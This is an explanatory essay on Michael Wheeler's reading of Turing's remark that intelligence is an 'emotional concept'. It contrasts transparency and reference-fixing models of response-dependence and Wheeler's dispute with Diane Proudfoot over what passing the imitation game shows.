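# Michael Wheeler on the Turing test and intelligence as a response-dependent concept

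## Turing's test and his claim that intelligence is an emotional concept

The Turing test is a proposed test of whether a machine can think. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in several forms between 1948 and 1952 and called it the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges text with two hidden players, a computer and a human, and must say which is which. Turing also wrote in 1948 that intelligence is an "emotional concept". In *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, asks what Turing meant and how the remark bears on the purpose of the test. He argues that Turing took intelligence to depend partly on how people respond to a thing. On this reading, those responses settle only provisionally what the word "intelligence" refers to, and the organisation of the thing's inner information processing finally decides whether it is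 intelligent. Wheeler offers this as an account of Turing's view and leaves open whether intelligence really does depend on human responses.

Much of Wheeler's paper is an argument with Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In a 2013 article, she argued that Turing made intelligence depend on human responses. Wheeler agrees but thinks she is wrong about how the dependence works.

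### Three versions of the game

The earliest version of the test uses chess. It comes at the end of "Intelligent Machinery", a report Turing wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and Proudfoot quotes the passage at length in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works a "paper machine", carrying out a written chess program with pencil and paper (in 1948 hardly anyone had access to any other kind of programmable computer). C plays against either A or the paper machine, with moves passed between two rooms. Turing expected C to have trouble telling which opponent he had, and added that he had done roughly this experiment himself.

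Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, dropped the restriction to chess. He replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought hopeless as it stood, with a question about a game. Trying to answer the original question from the ordinary meanings of its words would lead to something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. In the first version of the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator puts typed questions to both to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. In the second version, a computer takes the man's part, a human being takes the woman's, and the interrogator has to work out which is human. The questions may touch almost any subject. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and an addition sum. The player answers the sum after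 thirty seconds and is wrong by exactly a hundred, an error that could help a computer pass for human, since being too good at arithmetic could reveal that it is a machine.

The last version comes from a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaces the lone interrogator and questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. They may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks", as Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. According to Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, Turing saw that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled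 might answer "machine" every time. Similarly, Wheeler says that judges who meet the players one by one regularly mistake human beings for machines. In the 1950 game, an interrogator can't answer "machine" every time, because one of the two players must be labelled "human". Both Proudfoot and Wheeler mean the 1950 game when they talk about the test.

### Scoring

Turing didn't specify how long the game should last or how many rounds it should have, and commentators disagree about what counts as passing. Right after describing the game with a man and a woman, Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often when a machine plays. Wheeler and Proudfoot take from this question the rule that the computer passes if it fools interrogators at least as often as a man imitating a woman does.

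Suppose interrogators play 100 games in which a man imitates a woman, and they pick the wrong player in 30 of them. They then play 100 games with the computer and pick the wrong player in 35. The computer passes because 35 is at least 30, even though the interrogators caught it in the other 65 games. If the man had fooled them 40 times, the computer would have failed with the same 35. The score it needs therefore depends on how well the man imitates a woman and how alert the interrogators are.

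The same figures can lead to a different result under other rules. Proudfoot mentions accounts on which the machine has to beat chance, so a computer with 35 successes in 100 fails whatever the man's score. Other accounts she mentions take the pass mark from Turing's 1950 forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. By that standard, 35 errors in 100 are enough for the machine to pass. But Turing was predicting progress, and he did not say that the figure was a pass mark. (On the radio two years later, he thought it would take at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.) He did say that the comparison with the man was to replace the original question, which seems reason enough to prefer it.

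### "Emotional rather than mathematical"

In his 1948 report, Turing noted that some people will not admit that humankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and that others feel that building such machines would be irreverent. He called these objections "purely emotional" and thought that they needed no refutation. As Wheeler points out, Turing then seemed to move in the opposite direction, saying that one cannot wholly ignore the objections because the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical".

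Turing explained the contrast in the report's last section, just before the chess experiment. He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if we see little plan behind it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people can therefore disagree about the same object, and the one who finds no intelligence in it will have worked out the rules it follows.

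Wheeler turns this into two definitions. A concept is mathematical if only the object's properties matter when someone judges whether the concept applies to it, and emotional if the judge's state of mind and training matter as much as those properties. Evenness would be a mathematical concept, because only the number's properties matter to the judgment, whatever the judge's mood or expertise. "Training" means how much the judge knows about the kind of thing in question, and "state of mind" includes outlooks, such as a religious one, as well as passing feelings. The label "emotional" is therefore a little misleading, and scholars dispute how much Turing meant by it.

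Read literally, Turing's sentence is about when people *regard* a thing as intelligent, which is a matter of psychology. It does not yet follow that a thing's being intelligent depends on anybody's state of mind. To reach that conclusion, Wheeler reads "regard" as "rightly regard", which he thinks is not unreasonable in context. Turing's wording alone does not require this reading. The best support for it is that the passage comes directly before a game whose outcome depends on what a player takes his opponent to be.

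### Why count the interrogator's mistakes?

Most people who write about the test have read Turing as some kind of behaviourist, who held that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence, whatever happens inside the machine. John Searle and Ned Block both read him this way, and both attack the view. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot (2020) quotes Block's version of it, that intelligence is a disposition to produce sensible verbal responses to verbal stimuli, whatever the stimuli may be.

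James Moor proposed the inductive reading instead. His reason for believing that other people think is that this belief is part of the theory he uses to explain their behavior, which posits inner information processes. He sees no reason why we could not come to know that a computer thinks in the same way. On this reading, passing the test is good evidence of intelligence but does not guarantee it. Later evidence, such as the machine playing badly in the next ten games, can overturn the verdict.

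Proudfoot objects that neither reading explains why Turing built the test as he did. The game records how often interrogators go wrong. A behaviourist who wanted to know what a machine can do would set it a series of tasks, with no need to hide it, have it deceive anyone or put a human being next to it. A behaviourist may reply that the interrogator is a measuring instrument and that her errors show how humanlike the machine's behaviour is. Proudfoot answers that she would be a poor instrument, because a machine may fool her only because she is gullible or its programmer is lucky.

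The behaviourist reading is easier to defend than Proudfoot allows. Open conversation has no set of correct answers, so a human judge may be the only means of assessing it. Proudfoot's own preferred scoring rule also partly corrects for gullibility, since an interrogator who believes anything will believe the man as well, which raises the score the computer has to match. The rule corrects less well for an interrogator who is shrewd about people but credulous about machines. The 1948 report is a bigger problem for the behaviourist reading, because in it Turing put the judge's state of mind and training on an equal footing with the properties of the object, which include its behaviour.

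Against Moor, Proudfoot cites a remark that Newman made in the 1952 broadcast. If he had understood the test properly, Newman said, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test is an indirect way of finding out about inner processes. Wheeler quotes the same remark as evidence for the behaviourist reading, but it is weak evidence for either argument. Proudfoot writes that Turing agreed with Newman. Wheeler says only that Turing did not object, which is safer because Jefferson spoke next and the talk moved on to whether machines can learn. Proudfoot makes a better point against Moor in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, where she argues that his reading leaves Turing with nothing to say about what intelligence is, except that it is some property indicated by success in the game. Yet Turing's 1948 report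 does discuss what sort of concept intelligence is.

### Concepts that depend on responses

Proudfoot equates Turing's "emotional concept" with what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. The extension of a concept is the set of things that fall under it, and a concept is response-dependent if the responses of certain subjects in certain conditions in some way determine its extension. Colours are the usual example; beauty and goodness are others. Wheeler gives a general schema, which comes to this:

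*x* is F if and only if observers O judge *x* to be F in conditions C, and this is true a priori.

For red, O might be people with normal sight and C might be good lighting. A tomato is then red if and only if it looks red to those people in that light. "Judge" here covers having a sensation or feeling as well as reaching a considered verdict.

A statement is true a priori if one can know it without investigating the world, by understanding the concepts in it. Compare the claim that ripe tomatoes are red. Somebody had to look. But if red is a response-dependent concept, nobody needs to run an experiment to learn that red things look red to normal viewers in good light, because that link is part of the concept. (Wheeler warns that the schema is too strict for one of the two models of response-dependence that he goes on to distinguish, and the a priori clause is what causes the trouble.)

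Any property can satisfy the schema trivially if the observers are described as people who judge it correctly. For example, let O be people who reliably recognise prime numbers, and let C be whatever conditions are good for recognising them. Then we can know a priori that a number is prime if and only if O judge it to be prime in C, yet primality does not depend on anybody's judgement. Crispin Wright calls such versions "whatever-it-takes" formulations. A serious account has to specify O and C without relying on the property itself, as "normal sight" and "good lighting" are at least meant to do.

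### Proudfoot's criterion

Applied to intelligence, the schema becomes "*x* is intelligent if and only if observers O judge *x* to be intelligent in conditions C." Proudfoot derives the criterion she attributes to Turing by removing part of this schema and using his own specifications for O and C.

Proudfoot drops the "only if". Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still be so unlike a person that it would lose the game. He noted that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Passing is therefore sufficient but not necessary for thinking, and a failure does not settle whether a machine thinks. The Turing scholar Jack Copeland makes the comparison with breathing unaided, which is enough to show that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Because passing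 is not necessary, the criterion is not a definition, and Turing said in the broadcast that he did not want to give one. Proudfoot also does not specify whether the basic schema holds a priori, including in her later restatement, *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022).

The conditions C are those of the unrestricted imitation game, in which the conversation can cover almost any topic. This is a far harder test than chess, which would not be enough because a machine can be good at it and at nothing else.

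The observer O is the "average interrogator" of the 1950 paper. Proudfoot explains this phrase by citing Turing's remark on the radio that the judge should not be an expert about machines. This requirement connects the game to the 1948 report. If people stop seeing intelligence in a thing once they have found out its rules, an expert's training will make her an unsuitable judge, however clever the machine is.

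Proudfoot adds that the game must take place in the actual world. This condition excludes machines that are possible only in imagination, especially a giant lookup table with a stored reply to every possible conversation. Turing cared about machines that somebody could build. When Newman raised a chess program that would need thousands of millions of years to find its move, Turing agreed that time was the real difficulty.

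On the response-dependent reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. The interrogator's responses therefore help to determine what falls under the concept, which they do not do on the behaviourist reading. The response-dependent reading also explains how Turing could replace "Can machines think?" with a question about doing well in a game, since doing well in the game is enough for a "yes" to the original question.

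Proudfoot deals with the word "appears" in a footnote, which requires the computer to fool the interrogator at least as often as the man does. Wheeler argues that this is simply what appearing intelligent means within the game. In this rather technical sense, the computer with the invented score of 35 appears intelligent even though interrogators identified it correctly 65 times in 100. The interrogator also judges only which player is human, not whether either is intelligent. Treating "taken for human" as "taken for intelligent" assumes that the interrogator believes the human player thinks. That is a safe enough assumption about most interrogators, but the score does not test it.

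## Two ways in which a concept can depend on human responses

Proudfoot's criterion gives interrogators a role in determining which computers are intelligent, but it does not specify how large a role. Wheeler finds two possibilities in the philosophical literature. In what he calls the transparency model, interrogators' responses settle whether a machine is intelligent, while in the reference-fixing model they only point to some hidden feature of the machine that settles it. His disagreement with Proudfoot depends on this distinction.

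### Red and water

On the transparency model, having a property is nothing more than producing the right response in the right subjects and conditions. Wheeler illustrates the model with red and associates it with Mark Johnston and Crispin Wright. If the model is right about red, a tomato is red simply because it gives people with normal sight red sensations in normal light. Chemists can find out which pigment produces the sensations, but they will not learn anything more about what redness is. A person with normal sight also cannot be wrong about the colour in normal light, because having the sensation already acquaints her with the property.

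On the reference-fixing model, which Wheeler attributes mainly to Philip Pettit, people's responses provisionally pick out a property, but its underlying nature settles what the concept applies to. Wheeler's example is water. People first identify water by its wet feel and its lack of colour or taste. They presume that something about the stuff accounts for these impressions, and they use the word "water" for whatever that is. It turned out to be H2O, so a liquid that is not H2O is not water, even if nobody can taste the difference.

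Philosophers often describe the first model as being about the property and the second as being about the concept. Wheeler, who credits the point to Wright, thinks this is misleading, because in both models responses help to determine which things fall under the concept and so have the property. The models differ in how responses are connected to the property. The connection is direct for red, and the concept is "transparent", meaning that an account of the responses is a complete account of the property. For water, the connection runs through a hidden nature, and the concept may be "opaque", because there is more to the property than we can learn from the responses.

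This is also why a single concept can't fit both models. Either there is more to being red than looking red to the right people or there isn't. Different concepts can fit different models. A word could also be ambiguous between a transparent concept and an opaque one, but then it would express two concepts.

Red is a disputed example. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, applies the reference-fixing model to it. On his account, "red" may refer to a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light of different wavelengths. It refers to that property because the property causes the appearances people rely on when they learn the word. One attraction of this account is that it lets us say, as we want to, that a tomato looks red *because* it is red, and mean this causally. If being red is just a disposition to look red, then looking red is the exercise of that disposition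 and not a separate effect, so it is unclear whether the causal claim still holds. Pettit notes that philosophers still dispute the point.

### The two versions of the claim about intelligence

Wheeler uses the models to state two versions of the response-dependence reading, both of which are claims about what Turing believed. On the transparency version, for a computer to be intelligent is just for an average interrogator to judge it intelligent in an unrestricted imitation game. Judging it intelligent here just means making enough mistakes for the computer to pass.

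On the reference-fixing version, the same mistakes make the computer count as intelligent only provisionally, on the presumption that it has whatever underlying nature intelligence turns out to have. If it lacks that nature, it was never intelligent, even if it fooled many people.

Wheeler proposes that the underlying nature of intelligence is a computational profile, as the underlying nature of water is a chemical structure. A computational profile is the organisation of a system's inner information processing, and different physical materials could realise the same one. Philosophers of mind once hoped to match each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. They largely gave this up because thinkers could be made of different materials (Martians are the usual example), and many turned to functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do within a system. A computational profile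 is one way to develop functionalism. It also fits a common view in AI that the right behaviour doesn't make a system intelligent if the wrong kind of process produces it.

Someone might also argue directly for the transparency model on the grounds that intelligence almost certainly has no single physical nature, so the responses have nothing to point to. Wheeler's proposal lets him answer that they point to a form of organisation. He does not say which form, but it might be the rule-governed handling of symbols, a network of simple connected units, a system that constantly predicts its own inputs, or something else.

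### Siberian water and fool's gold

On the reference-fixing model, a substance's underlying nature and the responses it produces can fail to match in two ways. In Wheeler's example of the first, which he takes from Wright, a tiny sample of H2O somewhere in Siberia never looks, feels or tastes like water to anyone, even in the best conditions. We would surely still call it water. Fool's gold is an example of the second. It reliably produces the usual responses, but we would not count it as gold because its nature differs from that of nearly all the samples that fixed the word's reference.

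These cases undermine the general schema's principle that, a priori, something is F if and only if it is judged to be F. The "only if" fails because the Siberian sample is water but nobody judges it to be. The "if" fails because fool's gold is judged to be gold but isn't. Even if the world happened to contain no such cases, people would have to investigate to find that out, so the principle would not be a priori. Proudfoot's criterion keeps only the "if", but fool's gold raises the same problem for it. For intelligence, the counterpart of fool's gold is a machine that passes Turing's test but has the wrong computational profile.

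Wheeler says that the reference-fixing model "plausibly" loses the a priori principle, but Pettit thinks he can keep one. On his version, it is a priori that a thing counts as red if and only if it would look red in favourable conditions, provided that redness is a property speakers can name. Favourable conditions are those without the factors that speakers discount when they try to agree on a single objective property. A defender of this version could say that something must be interfering with the Siberian sample's appearance. But Wright stipulates that the conditions are as favourable as they can be, and if that stipulation is coherent, the principle fails for the sample.

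Water is still linked to our responses in a weaker way. Anyone who understands how the word "water" got its reference can know, without doing chemistry, that water is whatever accounts for the usual watery impressions. Nimtz (2004) reports that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who made this account of words like "water" famous, likewise accept that fixing a word's reference yields some a priori knowledge. But they hold that all substantial truths about natural kinds have to be discovered. Similarly, we could know in advance that intelligence is whatever profile accounts for our taking things to be thinkers, but not that a particular machine has that profile.

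### Is the transparency model circular?

Wheeler regards the gap between response and nature as an advantage when the concept is intelligence. His first argument for this is that the transparency model threatens to be circular:

1. On the transparency model, being judged intelligent is all there is to a computer's being intelligent.
2. Making such a judgment is itself an exercise of intelligence.
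3. So the model explains intelligence in terms of intelligence.
4. An explanation of that kind may be uninformative.

Red does not raise the problem, because a sensation of red is not itself red. The reference-fixing model also avoids the problem. Interrogators still need intelligence to make their judgments, but the computer's computational profile ultimately makes it intelligent, and in principle someone could describe that profile without mentioning anyone's judgment.

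Premise 2 still applies to the transparency model even though the interrogator's verdict is only "this one is the human", because telling a person from a machine by conversation takes intelligence whatever word she uses for her verdict. Measuring that response does remove one circularity, since the word "intelligent" no longer appears in the judgment that is supposed to explain it. Accounts of colour have this kind of circularity anyway, because "looks red" contains "red".

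A better reply is that the circle is harmless, just as it is harmless to weigh flour on scales that themselves have weight. The real danger is a regress. If an interrogator's own intelligence consisted in a second interrogator's judging her intelligent, the second would need a third, and so on without end. Proudfoot's criterion avoids this regress because, as she formulates it in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, it applies only to computers, and the interrogator is a human being. But this restriction leaves human intelligence unexplained, and anyone who wanted a single transparent account of people and machines would have to deal with the regress.

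Wheeler claims only that circularity is a threat, and he deliberately does not explore possible replies. It looks like a mild threat to a criterion that applies only to computers.

The causal point about red might have served him better, though he doesn't use it. Suppose an interrogator takes a machine for a thinker, and somebody asks why. "Because it thinks" seems a possible answer. On the reference-fixing model it can be true, since the machine's profile produces its replies and the replies produce the verdict. On the transparency model, the machine's thinking consists in its power to bring about such verdicts, so it is hard to see how the thinking could also cause them. This argument would be open to the same dispute as the one about colour, but restricting the criterion to computers would not answer the argument.

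### A machine with stored answers

Wheeler's second argument concerns a conceivable machine that passes the test although its inner processes are of the wrong kind. If we learned how it worked, we would refuse to call it intelligent. On the behaviourist reading, we could not justify refusing, because the machine's behaviour has already made it intelligent. We could not justify it on the transparency model either, because the interrogators' responses have already made the machine intelligent. But on the reference-fixing model, we can withdraw a provisional verdict once we discover that the machine lacks the right profile.

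The best-known machine of this kind is Ned Block's. Its programmers write down everything an interrogator could type first, with a sensible reply to each remark, then everything she could type next, and so on to the end of the longest conversation allowed. During the game, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply stored beside it. Block thinks this machine "has all of the intelligence of a toaster", according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the Turing test. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) describes it as philosophical conventional wisdom that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, and objections like Block's help explain this attitude.

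Proudfoot's actual-world condition excludes this machine, because nobody could build it. If an interrogator had only 100 remarks to choose from at each turn, 50 exchanges would give 100<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>100</sup>, possible conversations, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott estimated that a realistic table for 50 exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries. Proudfoot notes that Block concedes the machine is logically but not physically possible.

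That is a good answer to the giant table, and defenders of the transparency model can give it as well as anyone. But it excludes the machine from the game without explaining what is wrong with how the machine produces its replies. It also leaves other cases open because, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out about a similar defence of the test, ruling out one way of faking intelligence does not rule out every physically possible way. Wheeler's argument therefore requires a machine that could be built and would pass with the wrong profile.

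Proudfoot raises the possibility that the calculations are mistaken, or that technology overcomes the obstacle, and somebody builds the table after all. Suppose so, and let it play alongside a second machine that has whatever profile really underlies intelligence. Both pass with the same score. The four views then give these verdicts:

| View | Both machines, before anyone looks inside | Machine with the right profile, after inspection | Machine with stored answers, after inspection |
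|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist reading | Intelligent | Intelligent | Intelligent |
| Inductive reading | Probably intelligent | More probably intelligent | Probably not intelligent |
| Transparency model | Intelligent | Intelligent | Intelligent |
| Reference-fixing model | Provisionally intelligent | Intelligent | Not intelligent |

The behaviourist reading and the transparency model agree here, but they would disagree if average interrogators became so shrewd that neither machine fooled them more than once in 100 games. The machines would behave as before, so a behaviourist would have no reason to change the verdict, but on the transparency model there would no longer be grounds for it.

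The last column is based on the assumption that stored answers are the wrong profile. McDermott is less sure. Proudfoot quotes his suggestion that a giant table could be "computationally equivalent to a very clever program indeed", in which case passing would not be a false positive even for those who care about inner states. Whether he is right depends on what "equivalent" means. The table and the clever program give the same output for every input but reach it by different steps. Wheeler needs those steps to matter. If matching inputs and outputs were enough for having the same profile, any machine with the right behaviour would have the right profile, and his view would become a form of behaviourism.

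### What the reference-fixing model costs

In the table, the reference-fixing model and Moor's inductive reading differ in little more than the word "provisionally". Wheeler grants that the inductive reading also leaves room to withdraw a verdict, but he shares Proudfoot's complaint that it can't explain why the test is built around an interrogator. On Wheeler's view, the interrogator's responses help to fix what "intelligence" refers to, while on Moor's they are only evidence about something the word already refers to. So if people had from the start taken some other kind of system for thinkers, Wheeler's view implies that the word would have referred to a different profile. On the inductive reading, those people would have been wrong about what was intelligent.

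That is a real difference, but it concerns how the word got its meaning. Pettit says of colour that the response explains why the word "red" refers to a certain property, but is not part of what the property is. Some philosophers would hesitate to call this response-dependence. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, defines a response-dependent account as one that identifies an attribute with a disposition to produce certain responses. Only the transparency model meets that definition, since a computational profile is not a disposition to impress interrogators. Proudfoot's other objection to Moor, that his reading leaves the nature of intelligence unspecified, also applies to Wheeler, at least until somebody finds the profile.

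Another difficulty is which samples fix the reference. With water, people could point to rivers and rain long before anyone knew any chemistry. Wheeler doesn't say what the corresponding samples are for intelligence. If they are human beings, then people fixed the reference by responding to one another, centuries before Turing described his game. The game can then only provide evidence that a machine resembles us, which is Moor's view. If the samples are the machines that pass, the first to pass might be the one with stored answers. It could hardly be fool's gold, because there would be no earlier samples for it to differ from. Pooling people and machines brings back the first problem, since people vastly outnumber the machines.

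Wheeler could reply that every round of the game includes a human player, so the interrogator has a genuine sample in front of her and in effect classes the machine with it. She would then be doing more than reading an instrument. But human beings would still be the standard, and whether the machine meets it depends on the machine's internal workings, so she can't settle that by her verdict.

Finally, thinkers may share no single profile. Wheeler says only that we might still hope to find one. A description loose enough to cover people and Martians might also cover some machines that he would want to exclude, and a stricter one might leave out the Martians. If no description works, "intelligence" might be like "jade", which people kept using for two minerals after learning that they were different. Speakers could likewise accept several profiles as kinds of intelligence, but they would need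 a reason other than a shared nature to accept those profiles and reject others.

The obvious candidate, that they all make a system seem intelligent to us, leads back to the transparency model. Pettit describes Johnston's theory of red this way, with redness as the property of having some lower-order property, "maybe this, maybe that", that makes a thing look red in suitable conditions. A theory of intelligence on the same pattern would need no shared profile, and it would count the machine with stored answers as intelligent.

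## Did Turing hold the view that Wheeler gives him?

Turing might have held the reference-fixing model whatever its costs. Wheeler's case that he did has three premises:

1. When Turing called intelligence an emotional concept, he meant that it is response-dependent.
2. Proudfoot, who also reads him this way, is committed to the transparency model.
3. Turing's own words fit the reference-fixing model better.

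The premise about Proudfoot only identifies Wheeler's opponent. If he has misdescribed her, he may still be right about Turing.

### A kind of concept or a kind of prejudice?

The philosopher Peter Millican doubts that Turing used "emotional" to mean response-dependent. In a 2021 chapter, which Proudfoot quotes in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, he takes the last section of the 1948 report to be about the "overcoming of prejudice". On his reading, Turing wanted us to guard against the influence of our assumptions on our judgments of intelligence. Bernardo Gonçalves, of Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, read the passage similarly in 2020. He thinks Turing called intelligence emotional to counter a bias towards the view that machines can never think.

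Turing's vocabulary gives this reading some support. He wrote of a "temptation to imagine intelligence", and people usually speak of temptation when they expect a mistake. Proudfoot answers that in the imitation game the interrogator is supposed to imagine intelligence in the machine, so Turing can't have thought that doing so is a mistake. That is a good answer if the prejudice is in favour of machines, but Gonçalves has in mind a prejudice against them, and someone who wanted to neutralise that prejudice would hide the machine behind a text channel.

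Her other answer is that Turing used the word "emotional" in three senses. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, distinguishes emotional concepts, which are response-dependent, from "purely emotional" objections, which are irrational and can't be answered by argument. Turing also spoke jokingly of communicating "unemotionally" with a simple learning machine, meaning by signals other than "pain" and "pleasure". A pain signal cancels a tentative entry in the machine's table of instructions, and a pleasure signal confirms it. Turing said this didn't presuppose that the machine had feelings. We therefore can't infer from the word alone that he thought judgments of intelligence were irrational, and she accuses Gonçalves of confusing the concept with the objections.

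But Turing himself connected the two senses of "emotional". He wrote that the purely emotional objections cannot be wholly ignored because the idea of intelligence is "itself emotional", which would make no sense as a reason if the word had changed its meaning halfway through. Wheeler's explanation keeps the connection, since on his account objections based on emotional concepts have some force against the idea of machine intelligence because that idea contains an emotional concept too. So the two senses are probably related, and Proudfoot separates them too sharply. This still doesn't make Millican right, because Turing explained the term by the judge's "state of mind and training", and knowing how a machine works is not a prejudice.

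Proudfoot finds further support in what Turing said about free will. Critics of early computers insisted that a machine could do only what its operators told it to. Turing replaced the question of whether a machine can originate anything with the question of whether it can surprise us. He admitted that some surprises merely showed he had calculated carelessly. But if a machine did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". Proudfoot concludes that he treated free will as response-dependent too. On the criterion she attributes to him, a computer acts freely if it appears to do so to average teachers who are training it to generalise from experience.

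The parallel makes it less likely that the 1948 passage was a slip. However, in the 1951 broadcast that includes the "inclined to say" remark, Turing also spoke of making a machine *appear* to have free will, and allowed that our own feeling of free will might be an illusion. If appearing to have free will were enough for having it, it is hard to see how that feeling could be an illusion.

Millican also warns against reading Turing too literally. He cites Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and student, who recalled that Turing intended the 1950 paper less as philosophy than as propaganda. Proudfoot replies, rightly it seems, that Turing explained the emotional concept in a report for the Executive Committee of the National Physical Laboratory, an unlikely audience for propaganda.

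### Subjective judgments and social ones

Gonçalves also thinks an emotional concept would have been useless to Turing. He calls it "mathematically empty" and says nobody could come close to building an intelligent machine with it. Gonçalves considers a judgment objective only if it depends solely on properties of the object that a scientific instrument can measure.

Proudfoot concedes that Turing's criterion is subjective if "objective" means describing something independent of minds. But in another common sense, a judgment is objective if it is free from personal bias, and Turing built safeguards against bias into the game. The interrogator can't see the machine, so its looks don't count against it. She also questions a human and a machine side by side, so a general tendency to see minds everywhere should affect her judgment of both. The test can still be useful to engineers even if it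 doesn't tell them how to succeed, because they need to know when they have succeeded. Wheeler could answer Gonçalves more directly, because on the reference-fixing model a property of the machine determines whether it is intelligent.

Shlomo Danziger accepts that intelligence depends on people, but he takes those people to be society as a whole. On his 2018 interpretation of Turing, a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as a potentially intelligent entity. Success in the game doesn't make the machine intelligent, but it would eventually cause people to see it that way.

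Proudfoot replies that Turing scorned the idea of settling whether machines can think by a Gallup poll. She adds that in a 1951 talk he set out to challenge the common belief that they can't. He also expected people to protest, "I wouldn't call it thinking", once they learned how a machine did something clever, so he could hardly have relied on such successes to win them over.

The remark about the poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because Turing was rejecting a survey of what people in 1950 meant by their words, whereas Danziger is concerned with what a society comes to accept. On that subject, Turing predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed enough for people to speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, suggests that Turing chose ordinary people as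 interrogators partly so that a machine's success in the test would mark this change. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes the test to be a way of making a judgment about intelligence, and attributes to Turing the view that whether we take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is".

But Turing could predict that opinion would change without holding that opinion decides whether machines can think. He called success in the game a criterion for thinking and did not make that criterion conditional on society's agreement. The response-dependence reading is still reasonable, although what he wrote doesn't require it.

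### Is Proudfoot committed to the transparency model?

Wheeler's main evidence is a passage from Proudfoot's 2013 article, where she wrote that evidence of a machine's inner computation is "not evidence of any response-dependent property, such as intelligence". According to Wheeler, this makes sense only on the transparency model. On the reference-fixing model, a computational profile can be evidence of intelligence, just as finding H2O is evidence of water.

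This inference doesn't follow, because the transparency model also allows for such evidence. Suppose that being red consists entirely in looking red to the right people. The pigment in a tin of paint is still good evidence that the paint will look red, and therefore that it is red. Similarly, an engineer who understood a program well enough might predict that it would pass Turing's test. On the transparency model, the profile can be evidence that the machine is intelligent, even though it isn't what makes the machine intelligent. Taken strictly, Proudfoot's remark is too strong for either model.

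Proudfoot's 2020 paper offers better evidence for Wheeler. She writes that if thinking is an emotional concept, there is no such thing as "intrinsic" thinking. She also writes that if colour is response-dependent, the radiation coming from an object is not enough to make it red, and that inner processing is likewise not enough to make a machine intelligent. Anyone who held the reference-fixing model would reject this.

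But Proudfoot also remarked, in 2013 and again in 2020, that it would be anachronistic to ask whether Turing meant the concept of intelligence or the property, since his words suggest both. In a chapter on Turing and free will, she uses the phrase "response-dependent concepts or properties". Wheeler answers that one concept can't fit both models, so it is charitable to attribute the transparency model to her, on which an account of the concept is already a complete account of the property. He admits that this looks like winning on a technicality.

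Proudfoot also draws on Pettit, the chief architect of the reference-fixing model, to show that Turing did not think intelligence was merely a matter of the observer's opinion. Similarly, she writes in her 2014 article that an entity's intelligence depends partly on its own response-independent qualities, which suggests that for Turing intelligence is real. Wheeler thinks it is up to Proudfoot to explain what entitles her to use these ideas.

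However, Wheeler overlooks a gap in his argument. He shows that Proudfoot must reject his reference-fixing model, because she says that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, and on that model a machine can pass and turn out not to be intelligent. But he does not quite show that she must accept his transparency version, on which there is nothing more to a computer's being intelligent than passing the test. She says only that passing is sufficient, so for her a computer might be intelligent and fail. She has not said what would make such a computer intelligent. It might be the responses of other people in other conditions, or something else entirely.

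### "As much by"

Wheeler's first textual argument for the reference-fixing model comes from the sentence in which Turing explains what an emotional concept is. Turing says that how far we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "the properties of the object under consideration", and a machine's computational profile is one of these properties. Wheeler says that the reference-fixing model makes better sense of the role these properties play, because on the transparency model the profile has no direct bearing on whether the machine is intelligent.

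But Turing wrote that our state of mind and training matter as much as the object's properties, and on Wheeler's model they don't. A machine with the wrong profile doesn't think, even if every interrogator takes it for a thinker. Proudfoot draws the opposite conclusion from the same sentence. She argues that if the judge matters as much as the object, no property of the object can be enough for thinking by itself, whereas on the reference-fixing model the right profile is enough.

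The transparency model does not give the two factors equal weight either, since the interrogators' verdict is final and the machine's properties matter only because they help to produce it. Read literally, the sentence is about what leads people to regard a thing as intelligent, so supporters of both models can accept it, as can behaviourists. It supports Wheeler only if one reads "regard" as "rightly regard" and ignores "as much".

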